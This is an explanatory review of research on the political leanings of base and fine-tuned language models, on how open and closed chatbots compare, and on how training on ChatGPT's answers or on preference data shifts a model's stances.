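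On speeches from the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the main center-left group and 17.8 for the main center-right group. Its perplexity was 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group, many of them far-right. In party manifestos in ten languages, social democrats were usually the most predictable of five party families and nationalists the least. Fine-tuning hardly changed the ranking of the European Parliament groups, and the base and tuned versions' perplexities correlated at 0.97 to 0.99.

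Base models favor large mainstream parties over smaller ones, with no steady trend from left to right. But a model can predict a party's speeches well because its training data contains many like them, or because they use stock phrases, and still not favor the party's policies when asked.

### Noise, cancellation or moderation

Base models' answers to questionnaires appear to be noise. The models often fail to answer, their answers spread evenly across the options when researchers shuffle the order, and automated scoring often misreads their replies. Among tuned models, Debevc and colleagues found a left-libertarian lean mainly in the larger ones, which engage with the propositions more reliably. The researchers therefore don't treat the lean as proof that every model has a stable political preference.

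When base models write free text, their left-leaning and right-leaning answers largely cancel out. Tam's base model argued for abortion rights after one prompt and against public health insurance after another. Rozado's free-text results still show a small left lean on average. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 leans the same way as its tuned versions, but more weakly.

None of these studies shows that base models are moderate. A moderate model would give a measured answer to each question, as Tam's tuned model did, and base models rarely, if ever, do that.

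A base model's score of zero is a poor baseline for judging what fine-tuning added. If a student model starts near zero and ends up left of center after training on ChatGPT's answers, it may have copied ChatGPT's lean, or it may only have learned to answer clearly enough for the test to detect a lean it already had.

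## The lean that tuned chatbots share

After post-training, which teaches a model to answer questions, chatbots from rival companies tend to answer political questions in similar ways. The broadest early evidence comes from Rozado, who tested 24 chatbots in December 2023 and January 2024. They included closed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and open ones from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. He chose them largely by their rank on a public leaderboard and skipped near-identical versions so that no single product could dominate the average. He gave each chatbot 11 political tests ten times, for a total of 2,640 tests.

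On the Political Compass, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which puts them in the left-libertarian quadrant. The standard deviations across models were 1.74 and 1.63, so both averages are more than two standard deviations from the center. If the models had answered at random, about as many would have landed on the right as on the left.

Quizzes that match people with parties gave the same result. In the American version of one quiz, the chatbots' answers fit the Democratic and Green parties better than the Republican and Libertarian parties. In the British version, they fit Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin better than the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. The evidence for the social half of the lean is slightly weaker than for the economic half, because on the Political Spectrum Quiz the models were left of center on economics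 and on "culture war" questions but showed no significant libertarian tendency.

The Nolan Test was the exception, rating most of the chatbots as centrists. It scores people on economic and personal freedom. The chatbots' economic score did not differ significantly from the midpoint, and their personal-freedom score averaged 57 out of 100. The World's Smallest Political Quiz uses the same two dimensions, but on it the chatbots averaged 33 for economic freedom and 71 for personal freedom, which made most of them progressives. Rozado could not explain the gap. Since the dimensions are the same, the wording and choice of questions probably account for much of it.

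Rozado reports no separate averages for open and closed models. He suggests that training on text written by ChatGPT might have passed its political lean to other chatbots, but he doubts that all 24 were trained on enough of it to determine their politics.

### Open and closed models side by side

A later study by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, makes the comparison possible. They asked each model for a short essay on every Political Compass proposition and had GPT-3.5 rate how far the essay agreed with it. On a sample of 248 essays, GPT-3.5 and the two researchers agreed on the direction 90 percent of the time. Anyone can download the weights of 13 of the 26 models.

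| Models | Average economic score | Economic range | Average social score | Social range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 open | −3.0 | −6.4 to −0.5 | −2.4 | −5.8 to 2.4 |
| 13 closed | −2.5 | −6.9 to 1.4 | −2.9 | −6.9 to 2.4 |

These averages leave out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its published coordinates are identical to those of Claude 2.1, probably because of a copying error. The open and closed averages differ by about half a point, while the models within each group differ by many points. Whether a company publishes a model's weights therefore predicts almost nothing about the model's lean.

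The table also shows that some open models are further left on economics than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 4 scored −6.4 and Google's open Gemma 3 scored −5.7. GPT-3.5 scored −3.0, and GPT-4o was close to the center at −0.4. If Llama 4 and Gemma 3 did learn from ChatGPT's answers, something else must have pushed them further left on economics. On the social axis, GPT-3.5 scored −6.4, more libertarian than any open model in the study, so copying could account for more of the social lean than the economic one.

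Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern with a stricter format that let eight models answer only "agree" or "disagree". Using the formula of Faulborn and colleagues, they scored the models on economic and social axes from −1 (left or libertarian) to 1 (right or authoritarian). All eight scored below zero on both. The four open models, from Meta and DeepSeek, averaged −0.83 on economics and −0.65 on social questions. The four closed models, from Google and OpenAI, averaged −0.74 and −0.50. Three of the open models scored −0.917 on economics, close to the left end of the scale. Scores this extreme are more likely when there is no neutral option.

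Open models resemble OpenAI's even more closely in ordinary writing tasks. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about," from real chatbot conversations in datasets including ShareGPT and WildChat. In November 2024 they tested GPT-4o-mini and seven open chatbots from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute. They counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue when at least half of its texts fell into the same category, from "only for" through "neutral" to "only against." They counted refusals separately.

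GPT-4o-mini had a clear stance on 180 of the 212 issues and took a side on 111 of them. The open models took sides on 91 to 106. Some of these issues are hardly contested (every model ought to write against domestic violence). But on 20 issues with American polling data, all eight models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters. Röttger and colleagues call the similarity between models striking.

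Meta and Alibaba don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether models trained on more ChatGPT text share its leanings more closely.

### Size and language

The lean varies with a model's size and with the language of the question. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass to seven open chatbots, all of them tuned, in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of each prompt. In all three model families, the larger versions were further toward the libertarian left. The 8-billion-weight version of Cohere's Aya Expanse landed in several different quarters of the compass depending on the language, while the 32-billion-weight version landed in a tight libertarian-left cluster for nearly every language.

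Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often broke the pattern. The smaller Aya model scored on the authoritarian right in Turkish, and the larger one moved only toward the center. The larger model's social scores still differed significantly between 53 of the 91 pairs of languages. English answers were among the furthest left.

Löhr and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-4.1-mini, whose scores moved about half a point toward the authoritarian right when they gave it the test in Czech instead of English. Their scale is only two points long, so that is a large change to get from translating the test.

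Student models could have picked up a strong lean in English equally well from ChatGPT's answers or from pretraining, because the datasets of those answers and the web pages used in pretraining are both largely in English.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of political bias within five weeks of each other in late 2025. Both companies used requests that users might make rather than questionnaires, and each graded the responses with its own models.

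OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization," and the charged conservative one contains the claim that the country is "being invaded." GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

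Scores run from 0 (objective) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored no worse than 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The models were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. Otherwise, the scores don't show which side a model favors, because one-sided coverage counts the same either way. The evaluation measures how often OpenAI's models break the company's own rules and doesn't place them on a political spectrum.

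OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. This figure depends mostly on how rarely users ask about politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would be a tenth of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as one to argue for the Democratic approach to healthcare and one to argue for the Republican approach. A model is even-handed if it helps equally well with both. The company tested six models on 1,350 pairs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89, and Llama 4 scored 66.

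Llama 4's low score depends partly on the grader. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic regraded 250 prompts with GPT-5, and the two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed although one sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked. Anthropic also ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the instructions a company puts before every conversation, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic's system prompt tells Claude to be balanced, which probably helped Claude's score.

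### Two tests from 2026

The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions in June 2026 and recorded whether each answer argued only the left-leaning side, only the right-leaning side, or both. The Decoder reports the results in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It supported higher taxes on the wealthy and government health insurance for everyone. DeepSeek V4 Pro argued only the left-leaning side in 70 percent of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent, and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time.

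The sixth chatbot was Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles. Half of its answers were one-sidedly left, twelve times as many as leaned right. Gab evidently failed to make Arya conservative, which suggests that the chatbot inherited much of its behavior from whatever model or data Gab started with.

A Swedish study from the same summer, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. It adapted the IssueBench method to Sweden's September election. The researchers combined 97 propositions from voting-advice websites and ten of their own with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, press releases and social media posts. Six models wrote 148,302 texts in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts by stance, and human coders had not finished checking its labels when the study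 appeared.

The researchers used each model's texts to score its position on each proposition from −2 (always against) to 2 (always for). On average, all six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, 1.45 to 1.52 points away. The other parties were only slightly further away, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The models "often end up somewhere towards the middle," Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

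### Why the results disagree

Both 2026 tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so newer versions can't explain the whole difference. The conflict is clearest in OpenAI's results.

| Developer | Even-handedness (Anthropic, 2025) | Left-only answers (Washington Post, 2026) | Issues with mostly neutral texts, out of 107 (Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 77 |
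| Google | 97% | 7% | 43 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 31 |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 9 |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% | 11 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided chatbot in the Post's test and the most neutral writer in the Swedish one. The kind of request probably accounts for much of the difference. A direct question, such as whether the country should keep the death penalty, invites a verdict, while a request for a memo or news article about a proposal invites background and arguments from several sides. Anthropic's test measures something different, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favor one when a user asks for its own answer.

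The Swedish tasks also pushed models toward agreement. Each combined a template with a proposition, producing requests such as writing about why Sweden should adopt the euro, and no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 propositions. The models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favor of creating a third legal gender and 0.79 in favor of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although Sweden's conservatives oppose the first and support the second. A model that supports both left-wing and right-wing proposals ends up closer to the middle, even if none of its texts are moderate.

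The models are close to every party partly because the voting websites code each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposition and so be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances that Bruinsma and colleagues measured fall within that range, from 1.45 to 1.92.

How far left a model appears also depends on the country whose politics it is measured against. The Post sorted arguments into left and right by American standards, under which government health insurance for everyone is a left-wing demand. In Sweden it is established policy, and a model that supports it looks ordinary. Bruinsma and colleagues give this as one reason models that lean Democratic in the United States look centrist in Sweden. But models don't always look centrist by European standards. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language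 Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' predicted votes with real ones and finds left-leaning or centrist tendencies, along with a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.

Newer models also haven't moved in the same direction on every measure. GPT-5 mini was among the models furthest left in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's test, at −6.2 on economics and −6.3 on social questions, in the same year that OpenAI reported lower bias for the GPT-5 family. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also asked models to write as people with eight kinds of extreme views, and measured how much of the political compass each model covered. GPT-5 mini covered 62.5 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for GPT-3.5. A model can therefore become more willing to argue for other people's views while its default answers move further from the center.

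### Grok, the partial exception

In the Swedish study, Grok's positions correlated with those of the other models at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest. Grok differed much more on some topics than on others, with the largest gaps on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposition | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
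| Create a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |

The gender propositions are the most informative, because one proposes a progressive reform and the other would reverse one. A model that simply agreed more often than its rivals would have scored higher on both, but Grok moved in the conservative direction each time. Across all the propositions, however, it was as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates, Sweden's main center-right party.

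American tests of Grok are also mixed. In the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot, including a one-sidedly conservative answer on transgender rights, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-played dilemmas, such as a union drive at work, and had versions of GPT, Claude and Grok grade the values in their replies from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between dilemmas that this average did not differ significantly from zero.

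The zero point of that scale is also off, since a deliberately balanced reply scored 15.5 when the researchers gave it to the graders. Relative to that score, the seven left-leaning models are only about 9 to 23 points to the left, and Grok is about as far to the right as the most liberal model is to the left.

Grok is similarly selective when it writes about politicians. xAI publishes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, and *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its articles on 1,022 American politicians with Wikipedia's. On average, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans are further right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats have about the same lean as Wikipedia's. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots to change noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

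Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, points out that Elon Musk has said Grok should be closer to his own political views. The uneven results suggest that xAI changed Grok's behavior on chosen topics and left much of the common lean in place on others. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. Grok used to cite OpenAI's policy, so it was certainly exposed to some chatbot output, but this doesn't show that the exposure influenced its politics.

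### Values beyond party politics

Chatbots agree on more than taxes and elections. Khetan and Khetan had their graders score ten values from 0 to 20, five typical of liberals and five of conservatives. The liberal values averaged 16.4 and the conservative ones 9.3. Egalitarianism scored 17.0 and collective responsibility 16.4, while deference to authority scored 6.1 and attachment to tradition 7.1. The models differed little on most values. The main exception was moral certainty, where Grok scored 17.9 and Claude 10.0.

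The study also included a base and a tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen, which had almost the same overall scores, 25.7 and 26.1. This is weak evidence that post-training adds no lean, because base models are poor at playing a part in a long conversation and the comparison covers only one model family in 20 scenarios. Many other studies found that tuning shifted a model's leanings.

Surveys of whole countries offer a wider comparison. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA from multiple-choice questions in two international surveys, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey. For a model *m* and a country *c*, they averaged over all questions the quantity

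1 − JSD(P_m, P_c)

P_m is the model's probability for each answer, and P_c is the share of people in the country who chose it. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A model scores better by matching how divided a population is, as well as its most popular answer.

By default, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the model's answers moved closer to that country's, though they sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of people who speak the language. The main experiments used a single tuned model from Anthropic, so they show that a company other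 than OpenAI produced a chatbot with Western opinions. They did not compare a base model with its tuned version, or ChatGPT with its imitators.

OpenAI's own models have a similar cultural profile. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five of them, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map that political scientists use to compare countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to "self-expression," which includes tolerance of foreigners and homosexuality, support for gender equality, and concern for the environment.

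All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, well toward the self-expression end. Telling the later models to answer as a person from a given country moved them closer to that country's real position in 71 to 81 percent of cases. Tao and colleagues tested no open models, so the study describes the values a student model could have copied from ChatGPT without showing that any did.

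Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, followed several families of open models from the base model through supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization, and measured how closely they matched national survey answers at each stage. Post-training tended to bring the models closer to American opinion than to opinion in countries such as China, Jordan and Nigeria.

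The last model in one of those families is Starling, an open chatbot trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. Its reward model scored the reply "I am from [country]" higher for Western, English-speaking countries than for many countries in Africa and the Middle East. GPT-4's judgments are a plausible source of that preference, but the weights the reward model started from already encoded preferences. The study compares stages of training but includes no matched family trained without OpenAI's outputs, so it can't separate the two sources.

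The most general claim about shared values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. For *Utility Engineering* they asked open and closed models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving an animal, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The model treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

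P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts a number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.6, and the chatbot should choose *x* about 73 percent of the time. If its actual choices closely fit such a formula, its preferences are consistent enough for the utilities to be meaningful.

As models scored higher on a general test of knowledge, the fit improved and their utilities grew more alike. On policy questions, the models clustered on the left in a comparison with simulated American politicians.

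Models can grow more alike as they become more capable even without a common teacher. Larger models learn more from their training data, and companies train on mostly the same web pages. Larger models also tend to answer more consistently, which by itself makes real similarities easier to detect. Mazeika and colleagues ordered the models by capability, not by exposure to ChatGPT's answers, so their results cannot show whether imitators converged faster than other models.

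## What fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers does to a model's stances

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same base model on different collections of OpenAI answers and measured the copies' stances during training.

### Tracking stances during training

The team fine-tuned four base models, Meta's Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. It trained each one separately on Alpaca, which contains answers written by text-davinci-003, and on the English part of WildChat, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer real users. The Alpaca runs used 46,801 examples and the WildChat runs 255,751, and each run went through its data three times. The team saved a copy of the model every 100 steps on Alpaca and every 500 steps on WildChat, and asked every saved copy the same questions.

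The questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people from 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The team rephrased the prompts as questions, dropped the purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics. Each model answered each question five times in free text. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two researchers checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 92 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93 percent of 25,000 answers, so using an OpenAI model as the judge probably didn't distort the results much.

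A model's position on a topic *T* is a set of three averages, one for each stance *s* (support, neutral or oppose):

v(T)_s = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ]

Here *x* is a question about the topic, *y* is the model's answer, and p is the probability that GPT-4o assigns to the label *s*. The *drift magnitude* is the change in one of these averages between the start of a training stage, *t*, and its end, *t′*:

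M = v_t′(T)_s − v_t(T)_s

The *drift time* measures how early the change came. It is the fraction of the stage's steps the model needed to come within the margin of error of its most extreme value. A drift time of 0.09 means the stance had nearly reached its peak or low point after 9 percent of the stage's steps.

### Two OpenAI datasets, two different results

On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised its average for neutral answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, or 9% of the way through training. The run took about 6,000 steps of 128 conversations each, so the model had seen roughly 69,000 conversations by then. Because the team saved its first copy of the model around that point, the shift may have come even earlier.

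Training the same base model on Alpaca changed its neutral answers by only 0.01 but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. In the other models and topics, training on WildChat also produced more neutral answers, and training on Alpaca more supportive ones.

Each student's mix of stances moved toward the mix in its fine-tuning data. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for examples similar to their 550 questions and had GPT-4o label the stance of each example. In WildChat, 72.3 percent were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67 percent were supportive. Ceron and colleagues found the same relationship in a much larger dataset, with a correlation of 0.96 between Olmo 3's stances after fine-tuning and those in the data.

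Most of the neutral examples in WildChat were refusals. In a sample of 500 neutral examples, 62 percent declined to take a position and 38 percent discussed the question in a balanced way. If that ratio holds throughout, about 45 percent of all the value-related examples were refusals and 27 percent were balanced answers. GPT-3.5 leans clearly left in Faulborn and colleagues' test, but a student model is trained only on GPT-3.5's replies to the users in the dataset, and in those replies GPT-3.5 often declined to take a side on contested topics.

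There is therefore no single ChatGPT lean for open models to copy. Two developers can both train on OpenAI's outputs and end up with one model that avoids political questions and another that takes sides. The experiment shows that students follow their data, but not which difference between the datasets mattered most, because Alpaca and WildChat have different teachers, different requests and answers of very different lengths. It also had no comparison run on another company's answers, so it can't show that OpenAI's answers push a student further left than Google's or Anthropic's would.

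### Whether "support" means left-leaning

Bhatia and colleagues attribute Alpaca's supportive answers to a general tendency toward agreement in synthetic datasets. A model that agrees with everything could look progressive because many of the topics are progressive causes. Support is the left-leaning answer on abortion, immigration, climate action, progressive economic policies, and gender and LGBTQ+ equality, but the right-leaning answer on the death penalty. Support for "religion and spirituality" is not clearly left- or right-leaning, and the label "racism" is so ambiguous that GPT-4o may have counted condemnations of racism as support.

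The death penalty is therefore the best test, because an agreeable model would support it and a left-leaning one would oppose it. The study's later experiments pushed the fine-tuned models toward supporting or opposing each topic, and the size of those shifts can be used to estimate where the models started. Average support can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. For example, the Alpaca-trained model's support for abortion fell by 0.46 in one experiment and rose by 0.41 in another, so it must have started between 0.46 and 0.59. The table applies this reasoning to four topics.

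| Topic | WildChat-trained: support | WildChat-trained: oppose | Alpaca-trained: support | Alpaca-trained: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5–11% | 3–9% | 46–59% | 17–30% |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights | 34–58% | 1–25% | 53–84% | 5–36% |
| Climate change action | 40–56% | 3–19% | 41–80% | 14–53% |
| Death penalty | 1–13% | 8–19% | 11–25% | 36–50% |

The ranges are approximate because the published figures are rounded. The WildChat-trained model is Llama 3 3B. The paper gives the same drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, probably because of a copying error, so the Alpaca columns could be for either model.

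The Alpaca-trained model supported abortion and gender equality more often than it opposed them, but opposed the death penalty more often than it supported it. Agreeableness alone can't explain that pattern, so the model did lean left. The WildChat-trained model was neutral at least 86 percent of the time on abortion and at least 79 percent on the death penalty. On gender equality and climate action it took sides more often, nearly always the progressive side. It leaned in a similar direction to the Alpaca-trained model, but refusals and balanced answers hid this on the most heated topics.

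The table covers only the period after fine-tuning, so some of this lean may have come from the base models.

### Why preference optimization usually changes little

After supervised fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues put the models through preference optimization on two standard datasets of 60,908 pairs each. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and Anthropic built HH-RLHF from human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers tried PPO, DPO and a newer method, SimPO, which trains the model until the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin. Unlike DPO, SimPO doesn't compare the model with an earlier version of itself.

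Preference training mostly left the models' stances where supervised fine-tuning had put them. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and style, so the training did little to push the models toward a different one. Bhatia and colleagues call this small difference in stance a low *value gap*.

The reported overall effect was "minimal," but some changes were substantial. Training on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, both more than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that Alpaca produced. GPT-4's ratings could therefore pass on some of its preferences even when nobody chose the response pairs for their politics.

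The researchers then tested whether a larger value gap mattered. They had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other marked the opposing answer. The table shows how far the preferred stance on immigration rose in each case.

| Method | WildChat-trained, support preferred | WildChat-trained, opposition preferred | Alpaca-trained, support preferred | Alpaca-trained, opposition preferred |
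|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

DPO changed the models' stances considerably in both directions. Bhatia and colleagues argue that it strengthens a model's existing stances when the data agrees with them and only partly reverses them when it doesn't. This fits some topics better than abortion, where the WildChat-trained model almost completely adopted whichever stance the data favored. Its support rose by 0.84 when the data favored support, and its opposition rose by 0.90 when the data favored opposition. PPO barely changed the WildChat-trained model's stances, which the researchers attribute to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they weakened the penalty, the stances moved further. But the Alpaca-trained model's stances changed a good deal under PPO when the data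 favored opposition, so the penalty doesn't always prevent large changes.

Two other studies suggest that later training can matter more than Bhatia and colleagues found with standard datasets. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias at each stage of Olmo 3 7B's training. The biased share rose from 17.8 percent in the base model to 35.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2 percent after DPO and 51.5 percent after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest single rise, but the two later stages together added nearly as much.

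*Digital Pantheon* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 27B to speak as a political party, using answers based on party manifestos. The paper argues that supervised fine-tuning alone changes the model's style but not its habit of encyclopedic neutrality, which returns when a user challenges the model. The training therefore also included direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A model that already has a strong habit may need contrasting answers to lose it, whereas the base models that Bhatia and colleagues used had no such habit.

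### LLaMA and Alpaca on the Political Compass

The closest published comparison of a base model with its ChatGPT-trained version is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), which gave the Political Compass Test to 14 language models, including Meta's LLaMA and its fine-tuned version, Alpaca. Feng and colleagues asked each model to respond to each proposition ten times in its own words, and used a smaller model to classify the responses as agreeing or disagreeing. In a sample of 110 responses, 30 took no clear stance, and the classifier matched human judges on 97 percent of the rest.

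According to The Decoder's *Researchers discover political biases within AI language models*, LLaMA was the most right-wing and authoritarian of the 14 models, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most left-libertarian. Alpaca, which was fine-tuned from LLaMA, was therefore less right-wing and authoritarian than LLaMA, as one would expect if it had copied the lean of OpenAI's models.

The comparison is weak evidence of copying. LLaMA is a base model, so some of the difference could come from Alpaca having learned to answer the question at all. Feng and colleagues also found that, on scales from -10 to 10, the models' economic scores averaged 0.87 points from the center and their social scores averaged 2.97, so any large difference between two models is more likely to be social than economic.

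Fine-tuning on text with no political content can move a model further than Alpaca moved. Kamal and colleagues found that training Llama 3 on mathematics problems changed its economic score by 3.2 points, and training Mistral on summaries of scientific papers changed its score by 4.3. Fine-tuning also pushed some models in opposite directions on the same axis. Nobody can tell how much of Alpaca's move came from the content of text-davinci-003's answers without comparing it to a LLaMA model trained on answers that didn't come from OpenAI.

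### How little data moves a model

Deliberate attempts to change a model's politics show how sensitive models are to their fine-tuning data. Rozado fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, with two passes through the data for each.

| Model | Human sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by authors such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
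| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by authors such as Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | A think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, and a book by Steve McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

LeftWingGPT moved left on the political orientation tests, RightWingGPT moved right, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the center. Each dataset was small. LeftWingGPT's had about an eighth as many examples as the WildChat data that Bhatia and colleagues used.

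GPT-3.5 also wrote some of the training text for all three models. Rozado prompted it for left-leaning answers for one dataset, right-leaning answers for another and conciliatory answers for the third. GPT-3.5 thus helped produce three models with different politics, because its answers took the positions Rozado asked for. An open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs learns the positions ChatGPT took without such instructions, or when users asked it to argue a side.

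Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, shifted the political stances of two open models with even less data. They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. Llama 3 70B selected the posts that expressed the intended politics and wrote an instruction that each post could answer, which produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. It also wrote pairs of opposing answers to the same instruction for DPO, 2,800 pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left. Training adjusted only a small fraction of the weights of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

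Both kinds of data moved the models toward the intended side. A few thousand pairs of answers that disagree about politics had an effect that tens of thousands of ordinary pairs mostly did not, which supports the value-gap explanation. Training on political posts without instructions worked poorly. Feng and colleagues found something similar when they continued pretraining two older models on partisan news and Reddit posts. Most of the shifts were small, and training for longer or on more text didn't push the models to the extremes. A few thousand question-and-answer examples can apparently do more than a much larger amount of partisan text, because the examples show the model how to respond when someone asks for its view.

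Agiza and colleagues' tests were fairly crude. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to five prompts, one of which was a duplicate. The prompts included requests for opinions of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. The results were also uneven. When asked about its ideology, the researchers' left-leaning Mistral model called itself a libertarian.

Unlike ordinary training data, the data in these experiments was almost entirely political. Still, a large dataset can contain enough political examples to affect a model's stances. If 1 percent of WildChat's 255,751 English training conversations touched on political questions, that would be about 2,600 examples, similar in number to Agiza and colleagues' opposing pairs. They would be milder and less consistent than those pairs, so their effect would probably be weaker.

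The starting model also limits the effect of the training data. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models to represent the opinions of political candidates, using arguments written by Llama 3.3 70B. Progressive arguments made the models much worse at representing right-wing candidates but did not consistently make them better at representing left-wing ones. Conservative arguments made the models worse at representing left-wing candidates, though less severely. The models' positions shifted similarly whether they were trained on conservative arguments or the study's default ones. The researchers suspect that the starting model, not the data, caused this shift.

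### Style, stance and ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained on a commercial model's answers picked up its style, persona and way of following instructions, but improved much less at getting facts right, writing code and solving problems. Human raters had trouble seeing the difference in ability because the imitations sounded like the original.

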